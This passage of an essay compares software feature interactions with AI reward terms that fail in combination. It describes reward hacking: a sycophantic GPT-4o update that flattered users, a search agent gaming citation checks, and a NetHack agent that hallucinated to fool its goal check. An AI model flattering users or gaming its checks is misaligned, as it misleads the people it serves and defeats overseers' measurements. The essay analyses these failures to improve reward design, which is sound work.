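# The software feature interaction problem as a precedent for reward terms that fail in combination

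## Features, feature interactions and rewards built from several terms

Feature interaction is a problem in software engineering. Programmers build a large system by adding features one at a time. Each feature works when its own developers test it, but then two of them interfere once a customer has both. Telephone companies ran into the problem first, followed by makers of cars, drones and smart-home devices.

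People who train AI systems build rewards in a similar way. A reward is the score that a system learns to raise during training, and it is often the sum of separate scores, such as those for correct answers, brevity and user approval. Each score can be sensible on its own while the sum favours behaviour that nobody wanted. Engineers have spent more than three decades developing methods for finding and resolving conflicts between features, and some of those methods may help reward designers.

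Statisticians use "feature interaction" differently. Their features are a model's input variables, such as a patient's age and weight, and two features interact when the effect of one on the prediction depends on the value of the other. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021), an essay about the software problem written for machine-learning readers, warns against confusing the two meanings.

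### Features and how they interact

A feature is an increment of functionality that developers add to a base system, usually with one coherent purpose. Call forwarding is a feature, and so is voice mail. Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, writes a system of this kind as a sum:

B + F1 + F2 + F3 + …

B is the base, here the plain service of ringing a telephone and connecting two people. Each F is a feature, and the plus sign stands for whatever operation joins the features. A feature interaction occurs when one feature changes the behaviour of another. Developers describe each feature separately, but the interactions are implicit in the plus sign, which makes them hard to see.

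*Feature interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2002), a review of the telephone research, gives two cases. In the first, a subscriber has both call waiting and call forwarding when busy. Call waiting plays a tone during a conversation to announce a second caller, whose call the subscriber can then answer. Call forwarding when busy sends the second caller to another number the subscriber has chosen. If the exchange forwards the second call, the subscriber gets no chance to answer it, and call waiting has failed. If the exchange plays the tone and holds the caller on the line, forwarding has failed. Neither feature contains a mistake, but their responses to the same event exclude each other.

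The second case involves three people. A has originating call screening, which blocks calls from A's line to listed numbers, including C's. B has call forwarding when busy, set to C. A dials B, which the screening allows. B is busy, so the exchange forwards the call and connects A to C despite the screening. If the exchange refuses to forward the call, B's feature fails instead. Such cases are much harder to detect. The two features belong to different customers, so a developer who checks only A's features will find nothing wrong. The features may also become active at different stages of the call and run in different parts of the network.

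Interactions are common even among a handful of features. Griffeth (1996), in *Making a Simple Interface Complex*, examined eight ordinary telephone features, including call waiting, three-way calling and the 911 emergency call. The specifications already listed 37 interactions, spread across 20 of the 28 possible pairs. This count leaves out the 56 possible groups of three. One cause of the interactions was a shortage of signals. A brief press on the hook, the "flash", can mean "start a new call", "add this person", "switch to the other caller" or "drop the last person", depending on which feature is active. The network usually avoided the ambiguity by switching one of the features off, and customers had to learn which.

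### A test for interactions

Engineers can turn the problem into a test, provided that each feature has an intent: a statement of what the feature should achieve, separate from the code that implements it. Write F1 ⊨ φ1 for "feature F1, added to the base system, satisfies intent φ1", and F1 ⊕ F2 for the two features combined. The test, in the form that Calder and colleagues give, is then:

If F1 ⊨ φ1 and F2 ⊨ φ2, does F1 ⊕ F2 ⊨ φ1 ∧ φ2?

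The sign ∧ means "and". If the answer is no, the features interact. In the first telephone case, φ1 requires that a busy subscriber can take every new call, and φ2 requires that every new call to a busy subscriber goes to the other number. No exchange can do both with the same call.

*Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (Chu, Shedden and colleagues, 2023) applies the same test to a drone that carries an organ between two hospitals. One feature plans the route so that the organ arrives in time. Another makes the drone land at the nearest safe place when the battery falls below 10%. The drone can satisfy both intents in calm air, but not when turbulence drains the battery halfway through the flight.

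The example shows that a feature works as intended only if certain assumptions about its surroundings hold. *Feature interaction* (Nhlabatsi, Laney and Nuseibeh, 2008) includes these assumptions when defining whether a feature meets its requirement. Specification S1 meets requirement R1 in context W1, S2 meets R2 in context W2, and the two features can interfere with each other where W1 and W2 overlap. In one case, a home security system records burglars on the same video recorder that an entertainment system uses for the seven o'clock news. Each feature works only if the recorder is free, so a burglar who arrives at half past seven is not recorded.

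The test also misses some bad combinations. Nhlabatsi and colleagues describe a mail system with an automatic holiday reply and a group address that forwards every message to all members. If someone writes to the group while a member is on holiday, the member's automatic reply goes to the group address, which forwards it to everyone, including the absent member. That member's account then replies again, and the cycle repeats endlessly. Both features fulfil their intents, but the system breaks a requirement that belongs to neither of them, that messages should not circulate for ever. Anyone who uses the test therefore needs a list of intents for the whole system as well as for each part.

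### Wanted and unwanted interactions

Not every interaction should be removed. Zave criticizes most of the literature for assuming that all interactions are bad, and offers "busy treatments" as a counterexample. These are features that handle a busy line, for instance by forwarding the call, trying again later or offering voice mail. Suppose each treatment has an action, a condition under which it applies, and a priority, and the system carries out only the applicable treatment with the highest priority. A subscriber has voice mail and forwarding, and forwarding ranks higher. When the line is busy, both conditions hold, so the system forwards the call and voice mail does nothing, although by its own description it should answer.

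The developers intended this. The priority list is a combination rule, the operation that joins the features, and it let them add B2 without changing B1. Without it, they would have had to change the condition of B1 from E1 to "E1 and not E2", and change it again for every later treatment that outranked B1. Yet the case fails a literal reading of the formal test, because B1 no longer does what it does alone. The remedy is to state the intent of B1 more carefully, as "voice mail should answer a busy line unless something of higher priority applies".

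Other interactions are useful because two features achieve something together. In one of Zave's examples, a physician calls a patient from home, and an identification feature displays the physician's professional number instead of the private one. When the patient calls back hours later, the physician has left home. Because the return call goes to the professional number, a second feature, Find Me, can locate the physician.

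The features alone do not always determine whether an interaction is good. Suppose Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. If Alice is on holiday and Bob is her secretary, working at Carol's desk, a call for Alice should go through to Carol's telephone. But if Bob is on holiday, Carol is his secretary and Alice is borrowing his office, the call should stay at Bob's desk, where Alice is. The settings are the same in both cases, but the intents differ. Managing interactions means finding them, sorting the good from the bad, preventing the bad ones and keeping the good ones working. The sorting requires judgement about what people want.

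### A short history

Features became practical with computer-controlled telephone exchanges. AT&T opened the first electronic central office switch, the No. 1 ESS, in Succasunna, New Jersey, on 30 May 1965, according to McSorley and Freeman's article for the company. *A Voice Storage System* (1982), a Bell Labs paper, lists the services that followed: call waiting, call forwarding, three-way calling and speed calling. By the end of the 1980s, there were enough features to cause trouble. *Service Interaction Strategies for the Intelligent Network* (1989), also from Bell Labs, describes how engineers checked each new feature against each existing one, and calls the work a significant task. *Feature Interactions* (Apel, Atlee and colleagues, 2014) dates the telephone industry's crisis to the late 1980s. According to Kästner and colleagues, the problem was difficult partly because features now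 ran on equipment from many manufacturers and in the networks of several operators, so no single developer could foresee how they would combine. Research workshops on the problem began in 1992.

By 2005 researchers treated feature interaction as a general problem of software engineering, though *Foundations for Features* (2005) says that a simple and precise definition had proven difficult. Many of the new cases involved cars. Nhlabatsi and colleagues imagine a car waiting at a junction with its doors locked by the alarm system. Its crash protection unlocks the doors after a blow to the front bumper, so a thief can get in by hitting the bumper with a hammer. In *Why Feature Dependencies Challenge the Requirements Engineering of Automotive Systems* (2017), Vogelsang and Fuhrmann analysed the software design of a future vehicle and found that at least 85% of the features they examined depended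 on one another. Each dependency is a place where a conflict could arise.

Connected devices in the home came next. Zave, Cheung and Yarosh (2015) point out in *Toward user-centric feature composition for the Internet of Things* that these are easier in one respect, because a lamp or a thermostat can usually change its setting at any moment, whereas a telephone call passes through many states, and an action on it takes time and blocks other actions meanwhile. But devices in the home also affect one another through the room itself, which makes them harder to combine. Kästner and colleagues give the example of a heater, a ceiling fan and an automatic window, where the fan can blow the heater's warm air out of the window even if the three controllers exchange no messages.

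### Rewards with several terms

In reinforcement learning, a model acts, a scoring procedure assigns a reward to each action, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The result is a policy, a mapping from situations to actions. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a response, or a series of steps if the model uses tools. *CorrGRPO* (2026) describes the aim as maximizing the policy's expected total reward.

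A reward term is one scored component of that total, such as correctness or brevity, and the composite reward is the single number that training uses. The simplest combination rule is a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each r is the score on one term and each w is a weight that the designer chooses. *Knowing What to Solve Before How* (2026), for example, trains a model to sketch an approach to a mathematics problem before it plans the solution. Its reward adds scores for the outcome, for how well the plan follows the sketch, and for format, then subtracts a penalty for style. The penalty is meant to stop the model from raising the second score by writing the derivation into the sketch, which would defeat the purpose of having one. This is a wanted interaction in Zave's sense, because the designers added one term to restrain another.

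A sum of reward terms can rank a wrong answer above a correct one. Suppose each term scores 0 or 1, and the weights are 1 for correctness and 0.6 each for brevity and user approval. A correct answer that is long and unwelcome gets a total of 1, but a wrong answer that is short and flattering gets 1.2.

| | Correctness (weight 1) | Brevity (weight 0.6) | Approval (weight 0.6) | Composite reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
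| Answer A | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 + 0.06 + 0.06 = 1.12 |
| Answer B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.20 |

B, the wrong answer, wins because it gains 0.54 on each of the two smaller terms, and the total of 1.08 is more than the 1 it loses on correctness. If correctness were combined with only brevity or only approval, A would win by 1.06 to 0.60, so a designer who tried the extra terms one at a time would have seen no problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training a model that uses tools, identifies the same weakness in a real weighted sum. The model earned its points for grounding (tying its answer to what the tools returned) whether or not the answer was correct.

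Many current systems use group-relative training, in which the model gives several answers to the same prompt. The algorithm calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If A and B are the whole group, A's advantage is about −0.71 and B's is about +0.71, however narrow B's lead. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *GDPO* that in a group of two, total rewards of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 2, so an answer that satisfies two terms gets no larger an advantage than an answer that satisfies one.

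### Misspecification and hacking

A reward is misspecified when maximizing it does not produce what its designers wanted. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) give a more exact and stricter definition in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They write r* for the true objective, which nobody can measure directly, and r̃ for the reward that training uses in its place. By their definition, r̃ is misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the order in which r* ranks the possible answers. This counts every swapped pair, even a pair of poor answers that no trained policy would give. If the designers care most about correctness, the table is an example, since r* ranks A first and the sum ranks B first.

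Reward hacking occurs when a policy exploits the error, so that the measured reward rises while the intended result stays flat or gets worse. Some theorists require the true reward to fall, but that would exclude a pattern that *What Broke & Why* mentions, in which the format score rose while accuracy stayed the same. A misspecified reward may do no harm for a long time. Wang and colleagues observe that a high score usually does go with good work early in training, and that the trouble starts when further optimization pushes the policy towards kinds of output that were rare when the evaluator was built. A novel environment, one with situations or options that were absent when the designers wrote and tested the reward, can expose the same error. For example, the summed reward would have looked sound if no answer like B came up in testing.

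Pan and colleagues (2022) sorted these errors into three kinds, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists as misweighting, ontological and scope errors. In misweighting, the terms are right but their relative weights are wrong. In an ontological error, the reward measures a different quantity from the one that matters, such as approval instead of helpfulness. In a scope error, the reward measures the right quantity, but only in some of the situations where it matters. Misweighting is the easiest to repair. Raising the weight of correctness to 1.5 puts A back in front, by 1.62 to 1.20. Reweighting cannot make approval a measure of helpfulness or supply scores for situations that the designers left out.

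## Where reward terms resemble features and where they differ

Most parts of the telephone problem have a counterpart in a reward built from several terms.

| Telephone software | Training with a composite reward |
|---|---|
| Base system: plain calls between two people | The model before this stage of training |
| Feature, such as call forwarding | Reward term, such as user approval |
| Intent of the feature: callers to a busy line reach another number | Intent of the term: users get replies that help them |
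| Combination rule, such as a priority list | Combination rule, usually a weighted sum |
| A user's call, which activates certain features | A state of the environment, such as a prompt, which makes certain answers possible |
| What the exchange does with the call | What the trained policy does in that state |

A hidden conflict between two reward terms matters only when the policy reaches a state where a bad answer scores well, just as a hidden conflict between two telephone features matters only when a call activates both.

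Some common causes of feature interactions also apply to reward terms. Zave lists conflict over a shared resource, such as the voice channel to a user. Reward terms can conflict over the length of an answer when one rewards thorough explanation and another rewards brevity. Zave also lists assumptions about technology that become false when the technology changes. A grader (the program or model that computes a score) relies on assumptions about what answers a model can give, and these go out of date as models improve. The composite reward closely resembles an overloaded signal, such as the hook flash, which has several meanings. A total of 1.2 can come from a correct answer or from a flattering one, and the training algorithm receives only the total.

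The AI and telephone industries also divide the work in similar ways. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the field for the research group Epoch AI. They describe a market in which AI laboratories buy training tasks, each with its own grader, from specialized start-ups and data companies, and build others themselves. No single developer sees all the graders, just as no single developer saw all the features of a telephone network. But graders from different suppliers mostly score different tasks. They help train the same model, but their scores are only sometimes added together.

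### Three answers to one question

A small example shows how two sensible terms can favour an answer that neither would have selected. Suppose a user asks an assistant whether two medicines are safe to take together. One grader scores correctness by comparing the reply with a reference answer, and another predicts how much the user will approve. The assistant can give three replies:

- Option A states all the facts, including the danger, in a blunt way that users dislike.
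- Option B is a friendly message that admits the assistant cannot judge the case and gives the number of a pharmacist. It contains few of the facts in the reference answer.
- Option C gets most of the facts right, leaves out the danger and assures the user that there is nothing to worry about.

A and B are both acceptable, because neither misleads the user. C, a confident half-truth, is not.

| | Correctness | Approval | Equal sum | Acceptable? |
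|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Option B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Option C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | No |

Correctness alone selects A, and approval alone selects B. The sum selects C.

Equal weights are not the only ones with this result. Let w be the weight on correctness and 1 − w the weight on approval. The totals are then:

A: w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.8w

B: 0.2w + (1 − w) = 1 − 0.8w

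C: 0.7w + 0.7(1 − w) = 0.7

If w is the weight on correctness, C beats A when 0.2 + 0.8w < 0.7, or w < 0.625, and beats B when 1 − 0.8w < 0.7, or w > 0.375. So C scores highest for any w between 0.375 and 0.625, a quarter of the possible range. A designer who notices this can move w to 0.7, where A scores 0.76 and C still scores 0.70. But a slightly more accurate half-truth, with 0.8 for correctness and 0.7 for approval, would score 0.77 and beat A.

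Testing may not reveal any of this. Suppose the designers tested the reward only on questions whose answers users could check themselves, such as simple arithmetic. Those users notice that C is a half-truth, so its approval score is 0.2 and its total is 0.9. Each term passes its own test, and the sum passes too, because A and B have the highest totals, at 1.2 each. A telephone engineer who turns on call waiting and call forwarding and then calls the busy line will see the conflict at once. With this reward, even a test of the full combination doesn't reveal the problem, because C gets the highest total only in a novel environment, where users can't check what they read.

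### Paying for behaviour instead of prescribing it

A feature prescribes behaviour, such as forwarding a call when the line is busy. When two features prescribe incompatible actions, an engineer can find the contradiction by reading their specifications. A reward term only scores behaviour, and two scores cannot contradict each other because any two numbers can be added. The 1.4 for option C is a valid reward, so the training code will not report an error.

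The formal test for interactions therefore needs an extra step. Write π(r) for the policy that results from training on reward r. The question becomes:

If π(r₁) ⊨ φ₁ and π(r₂) ⊨ φ₂, does π(r₁ + r₂) ⊨ φ₁ ∧ φ₂?

To answer it, a designer has to know what training will do with the terms as well as what the terms say.

Training also searches for answers that get high reward, whereas callers mostly run into feature conflicts by accident. Some people do exploit features deliberately, such as the thief who opens a car by hitting its bumper, and Zave's list of causes includes people with conflicting goals who use their features against each other. But a telephone conflict that spoils one call in a thousand will probably keep spoiling about one in a thousand, while training can turn a rare bad answer into the usual one.

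How common it becomes depends partly on how far training lets the model move. Many training methods subtract a KL penalty, a charge that grows as the policy departs from the original model. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, start from a standard result about the best policy under such a penalty:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Here π₀(y) is the original model's probability of giving answer y, r(y) is the reward for that answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model gives option C once in a thousand replies and otherwise gives A and B equally often. Training on the equal sum raises C's share to about 5% with β = 0.05 and about 96% with β = 0.02. An engineer who ranked possible conflicts by how often they occur before training would have put this one near the bottom.

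### Trading one term for another

An answer can partly satisfy each of two reward terms, whereas a telephone exchange either forwards a call or does not. Designers often want such compromises. In one of Hamidieh and colleagues' experiments, a model learned to call software tools under a reward for correct calls and a smaller reward for short reasoning. With enough weight on brevity, its reasoning became much shorter while its calls stayed about as accurate. A designer can also adjust the weights on reward terms, an option that a telephone engineer with two incompatible features did not have.

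Raising a reward term's weight does not always raise its score, and designers cannot tell from the weighted sum alone when it will. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) trained two language models to turn written descriptions into diagrams of business processes. The reward combined scores for syntax, readability and faithfulness to the description. When they raised the weight on syntax from a third to 60%, the syntax score of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 0.926 to 0.662. Its other two scores also fell, and the number of valid diagrams it produced dropped from 102 to 82 out of 105. The same change made no significant difference to the syntax score of the other model, Qwen 2.5 14B. Extra weight on readability, however, raised Qwen's readability score from 0.923 to 0.946.

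Small changes can also have sudden effects. In the three-option example, the best answer remains A as the correctness weight falls from 1 to 0.63, then switches to C at 0.625. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves a related result for a simple model in which the designers also reward an intermediate step toward the goal. Once the reward for that step passes a threshold, the best policy under the mistaken reward becomes severely misaligned.

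Separately written reward terms may also use different scales, a problem that features don't have. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, studied a simulated rabbit that must find food and avoid a wolf. A separate module learned each task from its own reward, and the rabbit chose actions by adding up the modules' estimates of future reward. They then multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, to imitate a module written by another programmer. The rabbit's overall performance fell, even though each module still described its own task correctly.

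An impossibility result related to Arrow's theorem about voting limits how modules can be combined. With three or more possible actions, no combination rule can have every property a designer would reasonably want, including insensitivity to scale and a guarantee that no single module always decides. Designers can use a rule other than the sum, but any alternative will lack at least one of these properties.

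### One model for all the terms

Call forwarding has its own code, which an engineer can read, record when it runs, or switch off for one customer. Reward terms all adjust the same parameters during training, and afterwards no identifiable part of the model corresponds to the term for brevity or the term for approval, so removing a term usually means training again.

Different terms can also push behaviour in the same direction. Hamidieh and colleagues trained 20 copies of a model, each on a different automatic score, such as formality or variety of vocabulary. The changes to the parameters had little in common, but the changes in what the models were likely to write varied along only about half as many directions as the scores did. A designer therefore cannot assume that two terms with independent definitions will have independent effects.

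Whether two reward terms conflict may depend on the model as well as the terms. *GD²PO* (2026) measured how often rewards disagreed during training on tool use. Three rewards conflicted more often than two in the early stages. In some models the conflicts were concentrated near the start, and in others they lasted longer or peaked later. Rombach and colleagues also found a difference between models when they removed the penalty for invalid diagrams. Qwen's syntax score fell from 0.888 to 0.750, but Llama's hardly changed. Reviewing a composite reward with one model is therefore weak evidence of how its terms will interact in another.

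The feature test assumes that each part works alone, and this assumption can fail for rewards. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) trained a search agent on correctness alone. The agent began to make excessive tool calls and training collapsed, so Verma stopped the run at about step 600. Runs with additional terms for the agent's behaviour lasted longer. One possible explanation, which Verma favours, is that when one term stops supplying a training signal, the others still do. If so, the terms depend on one another, and a designer who required each to work alone would reject a useful one.

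### Weak specifications

Every method for finding unwanted interactions depends on knowing what each part should achieve. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a thesis on reward design, says that designers often build rewards by hand through trial and error, revising them after each round of training. The intent may then exist only in the designer's head. One exception is *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (2021), which describes a method that generates a reward automatically from written requirements for safety, reaching a target, and comfort, ranked by priority.

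Kästner and colleagues argue that the feature interaction problem is stronger in systems built from several machine-learning models, because their specifications are weak. Their main example is a program that writes captions for photographs, which Nushi and colleagues analysed in 2017. One model detects objects, another writes 500 possible sentences about them, and a third picks the sentence that best fits the picture. For a picture of a cake, the program produced a caption about a blender sitting on top of it. The detector had reported, with low confidence, a blender that was not there. The language model had then written an implausible sentence, and the ranking model had chosen it. All three models contributed to the mistake, and no specification could settle which was at fault.

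Repairing one model could even make the result worse. The program described another picture as showing a teddy bear on top of a computer, though there was no computer. When the researchers corrected the list of detected objects, the new caption included a person who was not there either. Kästner and colleagues contrast this with tax software. Each part of a tax program has a right output for every input, so correcting one part cannot turn a correct tax return into a wrong one. A learned model has no such definition of a right output. Its developers expect it to be wrong sometimes, and people may disagree about whether a caption is good.

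Ordinary software has this problem too, and Kästner and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Most of its specifications are informal or unwritten, but developers can in principle write one when they need it. Feature interaction researchers have long worked with specifications that are incomplete or partly wrong, and Kästner and colleagues recommend their methods to machine-learning engineers: testing the whole system, isolating its components, and deciding in advance how to resolve conflicts between them.

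The essay is an argument by analogy, with no experiments of its own, and it concerns models rather than rewards. Its models remain separate after training and pass messages to one another, so an engineer can inspect each message or replace one model. Reward terms affect the system only during training, before anyone uses it. The specifications are also weak in a different place. A reward term is often ordinary code that assigns an exact score to every answer, but designers lack an equally exact statement of the quality that the score is supposed to measure.

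Still, rewards can show the same problem as the caption program. *HERALD* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examined a reward for agents that search for documents and cite them. It tested a form of cheating in which the agent's answer is edited to cite a real document that the agent never retrieved. Under the original reward, the worst such edit scored at least as well as the agent's own answer for 6.7% of the questions. A stronger penalty for these false citations reduced the figure to zero on 593 questions, but adding several more penalties raised it to 3.4%. The agent's own answer had sometimes already incurred one of the new penalties, and the false citation removed it, which offset part of the penalty for cheating.

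### Published work on the connection

No published work appears to apply feature interaction research to reward design. Six searches of preprints and the wider web found none, using "feature interaction" together with rewards, reinforcement learning, language-model agents or alignment. Simpkins and Isbell come closest from the reward side because they want programmers to be able to combine separately written modules without changing them. Kästner and colleagues come closest from the software side.

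Other researchers have worked on the same problem without drawing on the older feature interaction literature. *HERALD* treats a reward as a program to test, but its survey of related work does not mention feature interaction. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, includes a tool that labels pairs of terms as aligned, unrelated or in conflict. *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack* uses "misalignment by composition" to describe two rewards that produced good behaviour separately but not together. *SkillFusion* (2026) deals with conflicts between written skills that an agent loads for a task. These skills resemble features more closely than rewards do.

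Nobody has tested whether the software engineering methods for handling feature interactions improve a reward, so the case for borrowing them depends on how similar feature interactions are to reward terms that fail in combination.

### Is it one problem?

The best argument for treating the two problems as one is that designers are in the same position in both. They must divide a large task into parts because nobody can think about all of it at once. After testing the parts, they discover a requirement for the whole that no part was responsible for. In the medicine example, the requirement was that the assistant should not mislead anyone. In the mail system with automatic holiday replies, it was that messages should not circulate forever. Having designers write down such requirements and check the parts against them should help in either field, however the exchange or the model works internally.

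A sceptic can reply that a missing term for honesty explains the medicine example more simply. If designers add one that gives A and B a score of 1 and C a score of 0, the totals become 2.2, 2.2 and 1.4, so C no longer has the highest total. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* supports this diagnosis with a mathematical model in which a reward covers only some of the things that people care about. Under certain conditions, optimizing that reward without limit drives overall welfare arbitrarily low, and this can happen even when the terms that are present don't conflict. On this view, designers should spend their time looking for missing terms rather than studying the telephone literature.

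The sceptic is right that the reward in the example leaves out honesty, but the combination still matters. Each term alone also left out honesty and still selected an acceptable answer, so the omission did harm only when the two terms were added together. A designer who looks at how terms combine has a reason to ask what a compromise between them would look like, and the half-truth is an obvious candidate. The sceptic's point is stronger when a single term already fails, as when approval alone rewards flattery, because calling that failure an interaction would hide the fault in the term.

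*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) also gives evidence that dividing up reward design works well. In its experiments, people designed a separate reward for each of several environments, and a method then combined the rewards. This took less time than designing one reward for all the environments, and the result was closer to the best possible. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained about half of the relevant considerations. But these people were describing the same overall goal in different settings, which is easier than reconciling correctness with approval.

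The most serious objection to the comparison comes from a result by Hamidieh and colleagues, which suggests that reward terms obey a law that features lack. If each policy is optimal for its own term, and all of them start from the same model with the same KL penalty, the optimal policy for a weighted sum of the terms can be calculated from them. For each answer, one multiplies the change in log-probability that each term produced by that term's weight and adds the results. No such formula predicts what a telephone exchange will do from the separate behaviour of call waiting and call forwarding. The formula was fairly accurate in practice. On mathematics problems with rewards for correctness and length, the predicted policy came within 1.3 percentage points of the accuracy of a model trained on the sum, and within 15 tokens of its average answer length.

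A designer can use this law to predict option C's success before training on the sum, but only after identifying C as a possible answer. Compared with A, option C loses 15 units of log-probability under correctness and gains 25 under approval, and the net gain of 10 makes it about 22,000 times more likely relative to A than it was at the start. With β = 0.02, as before, the policies for correctness and approval would each give C less than once in a billion replies, so nobody would find it by reading their samples. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether their method predicts rare failures that are absent from its samples. Many training runs also use no KL penalty.

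The law therefore makes it easier to judge a known combination of terms, but the designer still has to think of the situations and answers in which the terms might conflict. Telephone engineers spent much of their effort on the same task, because the call that caused trouble was usually one nobody had thought to try.

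## Training runs in which reward terms failed together

The medicine example was invented, but developers have described similar failures in real training runs. Four accounts are detailed enough to examine. They concern a chatbot that began to flatter its users, a game-playing agent that fooled the check on its goal, a search agent that grew less accurate as its score rose, and a series of models that kept mentioning goblins.

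The formal test counts a failure as an interaction only if each term works as intended when used alone. None of the four cases clearly meets that condition, though the chatbot comes closest. In each of the other three, at least one term was faulty or useless by itself.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which by OpenAI's count had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

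In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, an explanation that points to a single bad measure. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its fuller account of 2 May, describes reward terms that failed in combination.

OpenAI's developers often test many small adjustments to training independently and then combine them into one updated model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward term based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment is that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

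A designer can weaken a term in this way without changing its weight. Suppose the primary term gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering reply 0.5, and each of three new terms gives the flattering reply an advantage of 0.2. The honest reply leads by 0.3 with one new term and by 0.1 with two, but trails by 0.1 with all three. Testing the new terms individually and in pairs would not reveal the problem.

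These numbers are invented, because OpenAI published no weights and no measurements of sycophancy. In the real case, the changes to memory and data were not reward terms, although OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some conversations. The interaction was therefore between a reward term and other parts of the training process and the product, so a review of the reward alone could have missed it.

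#### Why the tests missed it

Before the release, the combined model generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, even though the company's published principles for model behaviour discourage it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results than to the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

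The A/B test was a weaker check than it seemed because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data the new reward term used. A model that has learned to earn more thumbs-up will probably do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained to predict whether users would give an answer a "Love" reaction. Across ten past updates of the researchers' chatbot, the predicted rate of these reactions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate. The researchers still advised against relying on this score alone, because it mainly captures a positive tone. They paired it with checks for helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

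#### Was each change sound alone?

If the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal had been the only reward, it would probably still have failed, since OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

But OpenAI tested each change, including the signal, as an addition to the existing training process, with the primary reward still in place. This is closer to the software test, in which the base system is also present. On this reading, every change passed and the combination failed, so the case looks like a true interaction.

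That conclusion is weak because the changes "passed" without a measure of sycophancy, so OpenAI could not know whether a single change had already made the model somewhat more flattering. Such a measure might have shown a small increase from each change, as in the example with three terms, or a large increase from the thumbs signal and almost none from the rest. The second result would make this mostly a case of one bad term. Only training runs that left out one change at a time could separate the two explanations, and OpenAI reported none.

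OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its review process. It also promised to treat problems of personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B test looks good. It planned to let volunteers try some models early and to announce even subtle updates. These measures all concern the finished model and don't change how OpenAI combines adjustments it has tested separately, so they make a similar failure easier to catch but no less likely to arise.

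### An agent that hallucinated its goal

The oldest of the four cases comes from NetHack, a video game in which a player explores a dungeon full of monsters. The program generates a new dungeon for every game. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained agents on several NetHack tasks. The hardest was to find the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. The task reward was 50 points for standing next to the oracle and nothing otherwise. An agent that plays badly never gets that far, so it never receives a reward to learn from.

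The researchers therefore added a second reward, based on the short messages that NetHack displays, such as "The door opens" or "You kill the newt!" They showed the language model Llama 2 about 500,000 pairs of these messages from recorded games and asked which message in each pair indicated better play. They then trained a small network to predict Llama 2's preferences and used the network's score as the reward. The score for a message fell each time it reappeared in the same game, so that an agent could not keep gaining reward by repeating one action. The final reward was a weighted sum of the task reward, with a weight of 10, and the message reward, with a weight of 0.1.

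Neither reward alone brought the agent to the oracle. When trained on the sum of the two rewards, the agent completed the task about 30% of the time, averaged over ten training runs. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without learning from human play.

The researchers watched the agent and found that it almost never left the first level. It stayed alive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, then killed the mold and ate the corpse. In NetHack, a hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters, chosen at random. The agent then let a monster come near without attacking it, and with luck, the monster looked like the oracle. The program that awarded the 50 points only checked whether the character next to the agent looked like the oracle, so it marked the task complete.

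#### A faulty check and a new skill

Klissarov and colleagues coined the term "misalignment by composition" for this case. Two further experiments help show what each reward contributed.

| Reward | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Task reward alone | Learned nothing useful and never found the oracle |
| Message reward alone | Explored and played cautiously, but did not reach the oracle |
| Sum of both | "Succeeded" about 30% of the time by hallucinating |
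| Sum, with a check that the agent is not hallucinating | Still completed the task, but less often |
| Sum, with a reworded prompt for Llama 2 | Went down through the dungeon to look for the oracle |

The fourth row shows that the check was at fault, because the same two rewards produced real successes once the researchers repaired it. The flaw was already there when the agent trained on the task reward alone, but that agent was not competent enough to find it.

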